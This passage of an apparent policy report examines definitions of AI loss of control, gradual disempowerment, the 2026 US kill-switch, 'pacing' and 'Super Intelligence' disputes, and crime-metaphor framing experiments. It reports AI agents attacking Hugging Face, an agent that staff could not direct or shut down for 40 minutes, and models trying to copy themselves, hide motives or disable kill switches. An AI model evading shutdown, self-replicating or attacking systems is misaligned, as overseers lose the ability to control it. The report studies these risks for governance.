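A different clause of SB 53, on harm from catastrophic risks, would probably apply to the last version. Even so, a company that reports "one loss-of-control incident this year" tells the public very little unless it also says which definition it used.

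The EU Code is harder to apply. For 40 minutes the company's staff could neither direct the agent nor shut it down, which fits the Code's wording. But the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, and such risks must have a "significant impact on the Union market". Stix and colleagues conclude that the definition was probably never meant to include minor cases. This reading is reasonable, but the Code asks companies to assess risks before harm occurs, and 40 minutes without control at one waterworks would be good evidence of a risk to the other 399.

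### Control as getting what one wants

All these definitions start from the AI system and depend on whether people can still restrain it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that writers on the subject rarely explain what control is before they discuss its loss. They start from people instead and define control as "the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, and reliably achieve those goals", provided the outcome is not already certain. In their example, a farmer has a great harvest but stays hungry because he cannot cook. He has power over his fields but does not achieve his goal.

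On this account, a person, company or country needs four things to be in control. For example, a regional health board that wants its hospitals to have enough medicine would need all four.

- It must be able to set goals and change them. The board decides which medicines matter most, and decides again when an epidemic starts.
- It needs a working control loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Staff count the stock, work out what is missing and order it.
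- It needs "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics (the study of control and feedback) for having enough different responses to cope with whatever gets in the way. The board might need several suppliers, a reserve and time to react.
- The goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole. A purchasing department that cares only about low prices may leave the wards without antibiotics.

Control can fail at any of these points, and an AI system can cause the failure without gaining control of anything. Suppose every hospital in the region uses an AI program to order medicine. A rumour of a shortage spreads, and each program sensibly orders three times the usual amount. The suppliers run out, and the hospitals whose orders arrived last get nothing. No program has violated its instructions, and any hospital could switch its program off. Nobody has lost control under the Safety Report's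 definition, but the board can no longer get medicine to its patients.

Chin and colleagues add that control comes in levels and is relative to a person or group. A health board may lose control of its antibiotic supply and still run its hospitals. If a thief steals an AI model and uses it to commit fraud, control passes from the developer to the thief.

Chin and colleagues accept that their definition is broad. They write that the potential for loss of control, as they define it, has existed for a long time, and that AI far less capable than superintelligence can cause it. Human buyers who panicked at the same rumour would also have emptied the warehouses, so a regulator who adopted the definition would need a further test for what is special about AI. The definition also depends heavily on the words "plausibly attainable". People who got used to having less influence might set themselves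 smaller goals, achieve all of them, and count as being in control. Chin and colleagues partly guard against this by treating the abandonment of worthwhile goals as one way of losing control, but then somebody has to judge which goals were worthwhile.

### Gradual disempowerment

In their 2025 paper "Gradual Disempowerment", Jan Kulveit and his co-authors gave the best-known description of a gradual loss of control, with no single moment when it happens. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems take over more and more of these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want.

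This process can happen without AI systems rebelling. A company replaces its staff because its competitors have done so. A government that once relied on income tax comes to rely on the profits of automated firms, and so has less to fear from discontented workers. Those firms can spend some of their profits on lobbying for rules that suit them, and AI systems produce much of the news and entertainment that shapes voters' views. Each change may look sensible to the people who make it, and each makes the next one easier. In the end, people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", in the paper's words as quoted by Chin and colleagues.

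*Signals in the Noise* contrasts this with the older view of loss of control as a threshold, where a capable system is either under human control or not. It finds this older view in the work of the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, Paul Christiano described both possibilities in 2019. In one, AI systems that seek influence cause a sudden breakdown from which people cannot recover. In the other, the catastrophe unfolds slowly as people become unable to compete.

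One objection to this idea is that people could use AI to protect themselves. If the systems do what their users ask, voters and trade unions can ask them to spot the danger and help organise against it. Defenders of the idea would reply that seeing a danger is easier than acting on it together, because a company that keeps its human staff out of principle may go bankrupt. The disagreement is therefore much more about whether governments can coordinate than about how AI systems will behave.

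A second objection is that governments do not look after people only because they need their labour. Pensioners do little paid work, yet many governments spend a large part of their budgets on them. However, pensioners vote, and they have children and grandchildren who work. Nobody knows how well they would fare in a country where hardly anyone worked, so the example does not prove the objection right.

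Critics can also object to the word "humanity", because somebody will presumably own the automated firms, at least for a while, and those owners may become more powerful than anyone before them. "Oligarchy" may then describe the situation better than "disempowerment". Kulveit and his co-authors would need to show that the owners, too, eventually lose their influence, perhaps because competition forces them to leave their decisions to AI.

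The hardest objection to answer is that delegating a decision is not the same as losing control over it. A patient under anaesthetic has no control over the surgeon but has chosen the operation. Where people knowingly transfer decisions to AI, "handover" may be a better word than "loss". Such a choice is reassuring only as long as people can reverse it. If they have forgotten how to do the work themselves, or if any country that stopped using AI would fall behind its rivals, the right to reverse the choice may be of little use.

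Writers on loss of control disagree about whether to include disempowerment. The Safety Report distinguishes "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from "passive" loss, in which people rely on AI too much. Its chapter covers only the active kind. Stix and colleagues leave disempowerment out as too uncertain for their method. Gruetzemacher includes it under "accidental" loss of control and recommends automatic circuit-breakers for such accidents, like those that halt stock trading. Circuit-breakers suit a sudden market crash because they trigger at a set price and trading can resume soon afterwards. Dependence on AI has no such threshold, and if a society relied on AI for its food supply, a sudden shutdown would cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

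### Who had control before?

"Loss" implies that somebody had control before. In aviation and road safety this is usually true. Stix and colleagues found that regulators use "loss of control" for an aircraft that leaves its intended flight path and for a car that turns away from its driver's intended course. With AI, it is less clear who had control to begin with, or how well they exercised it.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) places loss of control at the point where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who said in 2025 that nobody really knows what a model is capable of until a company has deployed it to a million people. If he is right, developers have never been able to predict their models reliably, so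 they cannot lose that ability. They could still lose other parts of control. A company that runs a model on its own servers, for example, can switch it off today, whether or not it can predict what the model will do. A writer cited by Chin and colleagues therefore goes too far in concluding that people never had control over AI at all.

The phrase also implies that someone had control to lose. According to the Safety Report, a system must be outside "anyone's" control, so a dictator who used AI to rule a country would not count as an example. IST's definition refers to "the human operator", who may be a customer with no power to change the model. The clause on loss of control in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) leaves open whose control is lost, but the law's account of catastrophic risk also mentions a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".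 In the case of the burst pipe, the water company lost control of the agent, but the developer may have been able to shut it down all along.

Models with published weights also make loss of control harder to define. Once a developer releases the weights, users can stop their own copies, but nobody can stop every copy. The EU Code refers to the ability to "shut down a model", and whether people have lost that ability depends on whether "a model" means one copy or every copy. If it means every copy, developers deliberately give up the ability each time they publish a model's weights.

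Tkeshelashvili and colleagues try to clarify whose control is lost by distinguishing loss of control "to" AI, in which people gradually give up their power, from loss of control "of" AI, in which a system gets past its safety measures. They illustrate the difference with the Soviet Union, whose citizens gave up property and free speech to the party and then found that the system existed mainly to preserve itself. The example is awkward because most of those citizens had been subjects of the tsar, with little control to lose. But it does show that a system can get beyond its creators' control while people still hold every position in it.

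Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who argues that self-control is usually desirable but control over others, as in slavery, is not. This distinction could matter if AI systems ever had interests of their own. The word "loss" also implies that the earlier arrangement was the right one, and people who had no say in it may disagree.

### Reporting an event and tracking a process

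California's SB 53 specifies which incidents must be reported, who must report them and by when. Reports are due within 15 days of an incident's discovery, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53 Creating New Requirements for Developers* adds that the deadline is 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The purpose of reporting, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, is to let governments intervene before an incident becomes a catastrophe.

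The loss-of-control clause serves that purpose poorly because it applies only after somebody has died or been injured. No account of the July attack on Hugging Face mentions any injuries, so the clause would not have covered it. A rule that applied to any failed attempt to stop a model would give earlier warning, but it would also produce many reports of frozen programs.

The law also considers incidents one at a time. According to the newsletter's summary, it defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from "a single incident". A thousand separate failures that cost $2 million each would do $2 billion of damage, but none would come near the threshold. The state publishes an annual report that combines the incidents, which might reveal a trend, but only among events serious enough for developers to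 report.

Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, large developers define their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, argues that the law provides no systematic way to check whether developers comply, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the state's Attorney General. California will review some of the law's definitions every year. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) lists these as "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "loss of control".

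A law about a gradual process would have to require measurements on fixed dates, not only after an incident, much as regulators require banks to report their capital regularly whether or not the banks are in trouble. SB 53 sets a small precedent by requiring developers to send the state an assessment every three months of catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. While the bill was before the legislature, a California Assembly committee also proposed that developers disclose whether they could still shut down a model in a critical incident. A company can answer that question when nothing has gone wrong, and a change from "yes" to "partly" would be a warning.

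Deciding what else to measure is harder. IST proposes six warning levels based on seven kinds of behaviour, including deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources. At Level 1, only researchers have observed such behaviour. At Level 3, it appears consistently across several products in ordinary use, and at Level 5 corrective measures no longer work. This scale would detect a gradual rise in misbehaviour, but it would stay at zero if obedient systems took over one decision after another, as Kulveit and his co-authors fear.

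To detect a gradual loss of control, regulators would have to test the people as well as the machines. Suppose that an AI system recommends decisions on a city's housing benefit claims, and that officials overturn 8 per cent of its recommendations in the first year and 1 per cent in the fifth. The system may have improved, or the officials may have stopped reading the files. The city could find out by adding known errors to the files and counting how many the officials notice. If they noticed 90 per cent in the first year and 30 per cent in the fifth, they would have lost much of their control gradually, without any incident to report. The law would still have to name somebody who must act when the detection rate falls too low, and the city would need enough staff who could decide cases without the system.

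## Pace, brakes, guardrails and "super intelligence" in the 2026 policy dispute

Between July and November 2026, American politicians, AI executives and their employees argued about whether to slow AI down and who should have the power to do it. They called for a kill switch, ways to "pace" AI, guardrails, brakes and speed limits, terms taken mostly from driving and racing. President Donald Trump rejected much of this and renamed the technology.

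The words all suggest caution, but they describe different measures. Suppose a company plans to train four models next year, one every three months, and expects each to score 5 points higher than the last on some scale of ability.

| Request | What the company would have to do | Points gained in the year |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Train nothing for six months, then resume | 10 |
| Speed limit | Gain no more than 12 points a year | 12 |
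| Pace | Spend an extra month on safety checks for each model | 15 |
| Guardrail | Stop each model from helping with cyberattacks | 20 |
| Kill switch | Keep the means to shut its models down | 20, unless someone uses it |

A guardrail keeps cars on the road at any speed. "Brakes" is ambiguous, because people may mean having brakes or pressing them. "Pace" does not specify whether to speed up or slow down, since pacemakers in long-distance races help other runners go faster.

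### The AI Kill Switch Act

On July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Their press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), says that developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or fully shut down those systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or a shutdown. A company that defied an emergency shutdown order could pay up to $20 million a day, according to *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* in Tom's Hardware.

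A motorboat's kill switch is a cord clipped to the driver that stops the engine if the driver falls overboard. It affects one engine and one driver, and a stopped boat is seldom as dangerous as a runaway one. A widely used AI model runs as many copies for many customers, and shutting it down could harm any who depend on it for urgent work. The bill allows for this better than its title suggests, because it provides for a graduated response that starts with slowing a system down. Semafor raised a different problem, that models have tried to copy themselves elsewhere, hide their motives or disable the switch.

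The July attack illustrates a more ordinary problem, which is that a switch is of little use until someone notices it is needed. OpenAI could stop its agents but took days to notice the attack. The sponsors also describe the bill as covering incidents in which a "deployed" model goes rogue, but most of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Depending on how the law defined deployment, the government's new power might not cover the incident that prompted the bill.

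Officials had already shut down models without a kill switch. The bill's sponsors point out that the Commerce Department had used an export law against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company suspended both for several weeks. The bill would therefore mainly give the government a clearer legal power to do what it had already done.

Supporters of the bill disagreed about what it was for. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, argued that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", because customers will trust AI with more important work if its developers can stop it. He expected the bill to let American AI accelerate. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI welcomed the bill as a step towards dealing with the risk of human extinction.

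### From "pause" to "pace"

On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and 1,224 a day later (blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, which reprints the text). The signatories wrote that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

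The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause. The Next Web's headline left out this distinction and said that the signatories wanted a way to "slow AI down".

The best-known earlier letter, which the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023, asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The press simplified that request too. WIRED's headline was *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*, although people could have kept using ChatGPT during the pause. The 2023 letter set a threshold and a minimum length, so anyone could see that companies did not comply. The 2026 letter has neither, which makes it easier for a government to accept but makes the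 government's compliance harder to check.

The letter does not explain why its drafters chose "pace". Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, thinks one of their key moves was to distinguish pacing from older terms such as "pause", "slowdown" and "shutdown". People could then sign without believing that the time to act had come, or agreeing on how bad things might get. The signatories' statements support this explanation. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether slowing AI would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for it. His colleague Micah Carroll wrote that an indefinite ban on AI development might soon be needed. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies.

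Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the letter was too soft. He wrote that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once. He also objected to the phrase "address emerging risks", because he thought the public would take it to mean models that break out of tests, while many signatories meant machines that could replace humanity. Mowshowitz replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and, in his opinion, right. The ambiguity helped to collect signatures, but it also means that an official who agrees to develop "tools" may have a reporting system in mind when the person who asked for them wants a treaty.

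### Amodei's two essays

Dario Amodei, who had signed the letter, went further on September 12. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. In July, "pacing" had meant preparing the option to slow down, but Amodei now used it to mean slowing down. He added that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

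He proposed three steps. Each leading company would give evaluators the same sort of access that its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei also explained why he had thought a pause "made little sense" in 2023. Models could not yet act coherently or deceive people to any significant degree, so nobody had a good use for the extra time. He compared studying their safety to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He argued that researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what can go wrong, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

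That explains why he wanted to slow down in 2026 and not in 2023, but it would equally support a pause in 2026. A sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), gives his reasons for rejecting a pause. He considers a pause infeasible, and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because people would lose its benefits. He also believes that companies can build AI safely, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The sequel lists "speed limits", which he wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, separately from pacing. A speed limit is a more definite request than pacing, but inspectors would need a way to measure speed to enforce it.

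After an accident in a motor race, a pace car leads the field at reduced speed and nobody may overtake. Amodei wanted something similar for AI, writing that coordinated pacing would give companies time without sacrificing their commercial advantage or the American lead. Such an arrangement appeals most to whoever is in front. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning at the time and preparing to go public, and he objected to letting the industry police itself. His objection applies more to voluntary agreements among companies than to the parts of Amodei's plan that need governments.

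China had a stronger reason to complain. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also wanted to restrict the sale of advanced chips to China. The pace car metaphor doesn't fit this restriction, because a pace car slows the cars behind it without taking away their engines. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve American dominance.

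### Trump on guardrails and brakes

According to Alberto, Trump answered Amodei by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Axios reported in September that he thought the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president. This reverses the metaphor, because a guardrail protects a car even when the driver makes a mistake, while a president's protection depends on his judgment. Later that month, CBS News reported that he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Beall could have agreed with that, since a car can have good brakes without the driver using them.

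On September 29, Trump and six technology executives signed an agreement that set guardrails without calling them that. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* gives the agreement's title as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and to make sure the models don't accidentally hack into other systems. At each company, an internal team and then an outside auditor would check these controls, and a committee of the board would oversee the work. None of these measures limits how fast a company may develop AI.

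Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a testing method.

As Maui Now describes it, the GUARDRAILS Act, a bill in Congress, would block a December 2025 executive order so that states that pass their own AI laws do not lose federal money, but despite its name it would impose no safeguards on AI. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 71 per cent of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on AI. They could have had in mind the accord, the state laws, or something much tougher than either.

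### "Super intelligence"

Trump had also decided to rename AI, and on September 19 and 20 he ran online polls on possible names. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump rechristens artificial intelligence as ‘super intelligence’, dismisses AI risk concerns* reports that he dropped "Supreme Intelligence", which was losing badly, and blamed its association with the Supreme Court. He then offered a choice between "Superior Intelligence" and "Extreme Intelligence". Two days later he told the United Nations General Assembly that American documents would use "super intelligence". In the same speech he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology and likened warnings about AI to warnings about climate change, according to The Straits Times' *Trump renames AI ‘super intelligence’ as leaders jostle over dangers*.

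Trump made the name official with an executive order on September 29, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, directs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their reports, websites and letters. It also states that the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms in any applicable setting.

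Since Bostrom, researchers have usually used "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in virtually every field. The order instead gives "Super Intelligence" the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already had in federal law, which is broad enough to include an email spam filter. As Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explains, that definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set.

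Trump said he ordered the change because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* quotes a White House fact sheet saying that the new name conveys what current systems can really do. According to Hindustan Times, the aim was to improve public opinion of AI, which many Americans blamed for higher electricity prices and lost jobs.

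The order does not change any statute. It gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition and assess whether it should replace the existing one. Until Congress acts, agencies have to describe their duties under artificial intelligence laws as duties concerning Super Intelligence.

The new name makes it harder for officials to warn that AI could lead to superintelligence. They now have to write that Super Intelligence could lead to superintelligence, and only the capital letters and the space show that the sentence is not circular. The older meaning remains in use outside the executive branch. In 2025 over 50,000 people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which the AI Safety Newsletter reported under a headline about a "moratorium". In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial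 Superintelligence Act. In the government's new vocabulary, the act's title would seem to cover even America.gov, the portal that Trump launched on the day of the order to answer questions about public services.

The two meanings also affected diplomacy. After Trump met Xi Jinping, the US government announced on September 25 that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Axios and Reuters reported that the US said both sides had agreed to the term, while Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of it. In a statement a day later, China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the Express Tribune.

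Having two names for the same talks does little harm by itself, but the definition of "Super Intelligence" could affect which incidents the two governments have to report. Under the order's broad definition, a faulty spam filter could count as a Super Intelligence incident, while in the older sense there has not been one yet. Amodei avoided the problem in his November essay by calling the channel an "incident reporting hotline".

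The name of Trump's planned task force also changed. On September 19 he announced an "AI Force" and compared it to the Space Force, although he placed it within the existing justice system rather than the military. By October 4, when he chose Jay Clayton to lead it, it had become the "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo.

### Is it a race?

Most people in the dispute, including those who wanted to slow down, called AI development a race. The companies certainly compete. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing consensus that it was too risky for any laboratory to "pull the brake alone". Karpf, a critic of the companies, also describes a race for market share and investors' money. A company that slowed down by itself would probably lose customers even if everyone stopped using the word "race".

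A race implies more than rivalry because it has a finish line and a winner. Carmakers, for example, have competed for over a century without any of them winning. AI would have something like a finish line if the first country to build superintelligence gained a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense, but not if AI spread through the economy as electricity did. Trump assumed the first possibility when he told the United Nations that whoever wins super intelligence "wins".

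*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) argued that talk of a race is dangerous in itself. Governments that believe they are racing may neglect safety and overlook chances to cooperate, and their rivals may start to race in response. This argument is stronger for countries than for companies. A company can see its competitors' products and prices, but a government has to guess another government's intentions, partly from speeches. A Chinese official who heard Trump at the United Nations had a reason to ask for a larger budget. The official could also have cited American chip restrictions as evidence of the same rivalry, so it is hard to know how much the race metaphor contributed.

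People also draw different policies from the race metaphor. Trump concluded from the race that America should not brake. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and concluded that the racers must agree to slow down. His colleague Carroll doubted that any country would win. Amodei has long spoken of a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be the most responsible. In November he had to explain that this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, which is an easy misreading because races are usually won by going faster.

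### Objections to the whole vocabulary

The day before Trump signed the order, *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (Sinha, 2026) argued that Trump's new name for AI and the industry's warnings both rest on "broken metaphors". The old name was promotional too. The computer scientist John McCarthy used "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 funding proposal, largely to distinguish his project from cybernetics. Trump and Sinha both dislike the old name. Trump thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound unreal, while Sinha thinks "intelligence" invites people to compare software with human minds.

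The legal scholar Daniel Solove showed that privacy is a cluster of related protections with no single essence. Sinha thinks AI resists a single definition in much the same way, so lawmakers could write separate rules for hiring software, chatbots and hacking agents without first deciding what intelligence is. Sinha also claims that misleading language derails laws and policies. The executive order is poor evidence for this so far, because it changed the name but kept the legal definition.

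The science writer Philip Ball made a more sweeping complaint in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect magazine, where he called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". He was responding to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Ball objected that journalists accepted such claims because they assumed the people who build AI must know best. He wanted critics to challenge the framing instead of arguing about the probabilities.

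Ball is right that someone who can build a model is not necessarily good at forecasting the next decade, and Hubinger's figure is a personal judgment that nobody can check. Ball's account of where the story came from is less convincing. The earlier warnings he lists came from Bostrom, Stephen Hawking, Soares and Yudkowsky, none of whom ran an AI company, and Good and Vinge were writing decades before today's companies existed. Geoffrey Hinton worked in the industry but left Google to speak more freely. The origin of a warning also doesn't determine whether it is true. Hugging Face reported the July break-in before it knew that an AI company was responsible.

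In November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, issued a similar warning. Common Dreams reported that he had written that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people might lose control of it. The website clarified that he did not mean "superintelligence" as Trump's new word for AI. Wang wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" and called on the industry to depart from its default path.

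Unlike "explosion" and "takeoff", "handover" implies that somebody is handing something over and could refuse. Wang did not say who that was. The statistician Will Fithian complained that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that governments should make it do so. Fithian wanted companies to stop training new frontier models immediately and the United States to negotiate a deal with China. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein rejected the warning altogether. She saw no prospect of superintelligence and thought the danger came from the people who control the technology. Wang's phrase makes that possibility easy to miss, because a handover "to AI" would in practice begin as a handover to the companies that own it.

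### Which words reached official texts

Several contested terms got into bills, orders and agreements in 2026, but few of those texts had any legal force.

| Term | Text | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence | Executive order, September 29 | Binds federal agencies |
| Super Intelligence | White House Accord, September 29 | Signed, but voluntary |
| Kill switch | AI Kill Switch Act, July 23 | Bill |
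| Guardrails | GUARDRAILS Act | Bill |
| Superintelligence, in the older sense | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September | Bill |
| Pace | Employees' letter, July 28; Amodei's essays | Petition and proposals |

Trump's executive order is the only binding text in the table, and it mainly governs how officials write.

The order of events does not show that any of these words caused a policy. The kill-switch bill came five days before the employees' letter, so the letter cannot have inspired it, and both may have been responses to the attack on Hugging Face. The accord seems more likely to have been influenced in this way, because Amodei proposed outside evaluators 17 days before Trump and the companies agreed to outside auditors, and he signed the accord. But Coxon's resignation had alarmed the public before Amodei's essay appeared, and the leaders of more than 20 countries had called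 for binding safety measures by the time of the accord. The accord also left out the slower progress that "pacing" was supposed to mean.

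## Experiments on whether wording changes opinion

An experiment can test directly whether wording influences people, which the bills, letters and orders of 2026 cannot show. Researchers give randomly chosen groups the same facts in different words and compare their answers. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, there is a framing effect, a change in judgement that comes from the wording alone.

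People who say that words matter may mean that wording changes survey answers, beliefs months later, or the law. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, someone may briefly favour longer prison sentences after reading a frightening word and still vote as before. The best-known experiments are about crime and test only survey answers.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, tested whether people reason from what a metaphor implies. They first asked 28 people what a city should do about a real virus or a real wild beast. The respondents wanted to find the source of the virus and stop it spreading, and to hunt the beast down and cage or kill it. If metaphors guide thought, readers told that crime is a "virus" should want to treat its causes, and readers told that it is a "beast" should want to catch and punish criminals.

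In the first experiment, 485 students read a paragraph about rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting it. Both versions gave the same crime figures. The students then wrote what Addison should do. Among those who gave a usable answer, 74 per cent of the "beast" group proposed enforcement, such as more police or prisons, compared with 56 per cent of the "virus" group. The others proposed social reform, such as better schools. Allowing for chance, the true gap could be from about 9 to 26 percentage points. Only 3 per cent of the students named the metaphor as an influence on their answer, and most cited the statistics.

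In further experiments, a similar gap appeared when the reports differed by only one word, calling crime either a "beast" or a "virus" ravaging the city. The gap disappeared when people gave a synonym for one of the two words and then read a report that contained neither. It also disappeared when the metaphor came in the last sentence of the report instead of the first. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by shaping how people interpret what they read next.

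The LawAI review cites this research as evidence that a metaphor can move opinion without overturning the majority. That is true of the first experiment, but in the one-word experiment both the size of the effect and the majority view depended on how the researchers classified the answers. Many participants proposed only more police, so the researchers also asked them what police officers were for. After the researchers moved those who thought officers mainly prevent crime into the reform group, 59 per cent supported enforcement with "beast" and 37 per cent with "virus", so the majority view differed between the two words.

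### What a control condition changed

Comparing two metaphors can show that people respond to them differently, but not which metaphor caused the difference. In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) therefore added a version of the Addison report that began "Crime is a problem" instead of with a metaphor. The rest of the report contained phrases such as "defense systems have weakened", which suit both a sick body and a city under attack, so they also wrote versions without these phrases. In two of their four experiments, they asked people about crime policy both before and after they read the report.

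The experiments followed the design of *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013), which had found an effect when people chose from a list of policies. Participants ranked five policies, and their score was the number of enforcement policies in their top two. The average score rose from 1.16 before reading to 1.44 afterwards among 253 Dutch participants, and from 0.75 to 1.15 among 259 Americans. It rose by about the same amount whether the text described crime as a beast, a virus or a problem, and removing the supporting phrases made no difference.

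Steen and colleagues needed the new controls to see that reading about crime seemed to make people favour enforcement more, whatever the metaphor. Part of this increase may have come from a change in the question, which was first about large cities in general and then about a single city where crime was rising steeply. That change does not explain why they found no metaphor effect, however, since all the groups answered the same two questions.

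The first three experiments had only about a 28 per cent chance of detecting a small effect, so the researchers ran a fourth with 1,026 people and again found no effect. Enforcement was the first choice of 56 per cent of those who read "problem", 55 per cent of those who read "virus" and 53 per cent of those who read "beast".

In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied that people had come to see one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes, differently. Both teams had counted these programmes as enforcement. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), people had given them an average of 59 in the earlier research, but a new group in 2014 gave them 37. Thibodeau and Boroditsky recounted them as reform and combined part of the largest Steen experiment with a new one of their own. With this change, 34.0 per cent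 of "beast" readers and 29.6 per cent of "virus" readers chose enforcement. Under the old classification, "virus" readers in the same data had chosen it more often. Thibodeau and Boroditsky also objected that "problem" is not a neutral substitute for "beast", because it is less vivid as well as less metaphorical.

Finally, Thibodeau and Boroditsky left out the disputed policy and asked 521 people to choose between more street patrols and better education. In the "beast" group, 61.0 per cent chose patrols, compared with 53.4 per cent in the "virus" group. This 7.6-point gap has a margin of error of about 8.5 points, so it could be due to chance. They reported a statistically significant result, but their test seems to have compared the share of all answers that fitted the metaphor, 54.4 per cent, with an even split, which is less direct than comparing the two groups.

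| Experiment | Task | People | Enforcement, "beast" | Enforcement, "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, several phrases | Write a solution | 455 | 74% | 56% |
| Same, one word | Write a solution | 246 | 71% | 54% |
| Same, synonym only | Write a solution | 220 | 64% | 65% |
| Same, metaphor first | Choose what to investigate | 178 | 40% | 22% |
| Same, metaphor last | Choose what to investigate | 172 | 31% | 36% |
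| Steen and colleagues, 2014, largest | Rank five policies | 697 | 53% | 55% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015 | Choose one of two policies | 521 | 61% | 53% |

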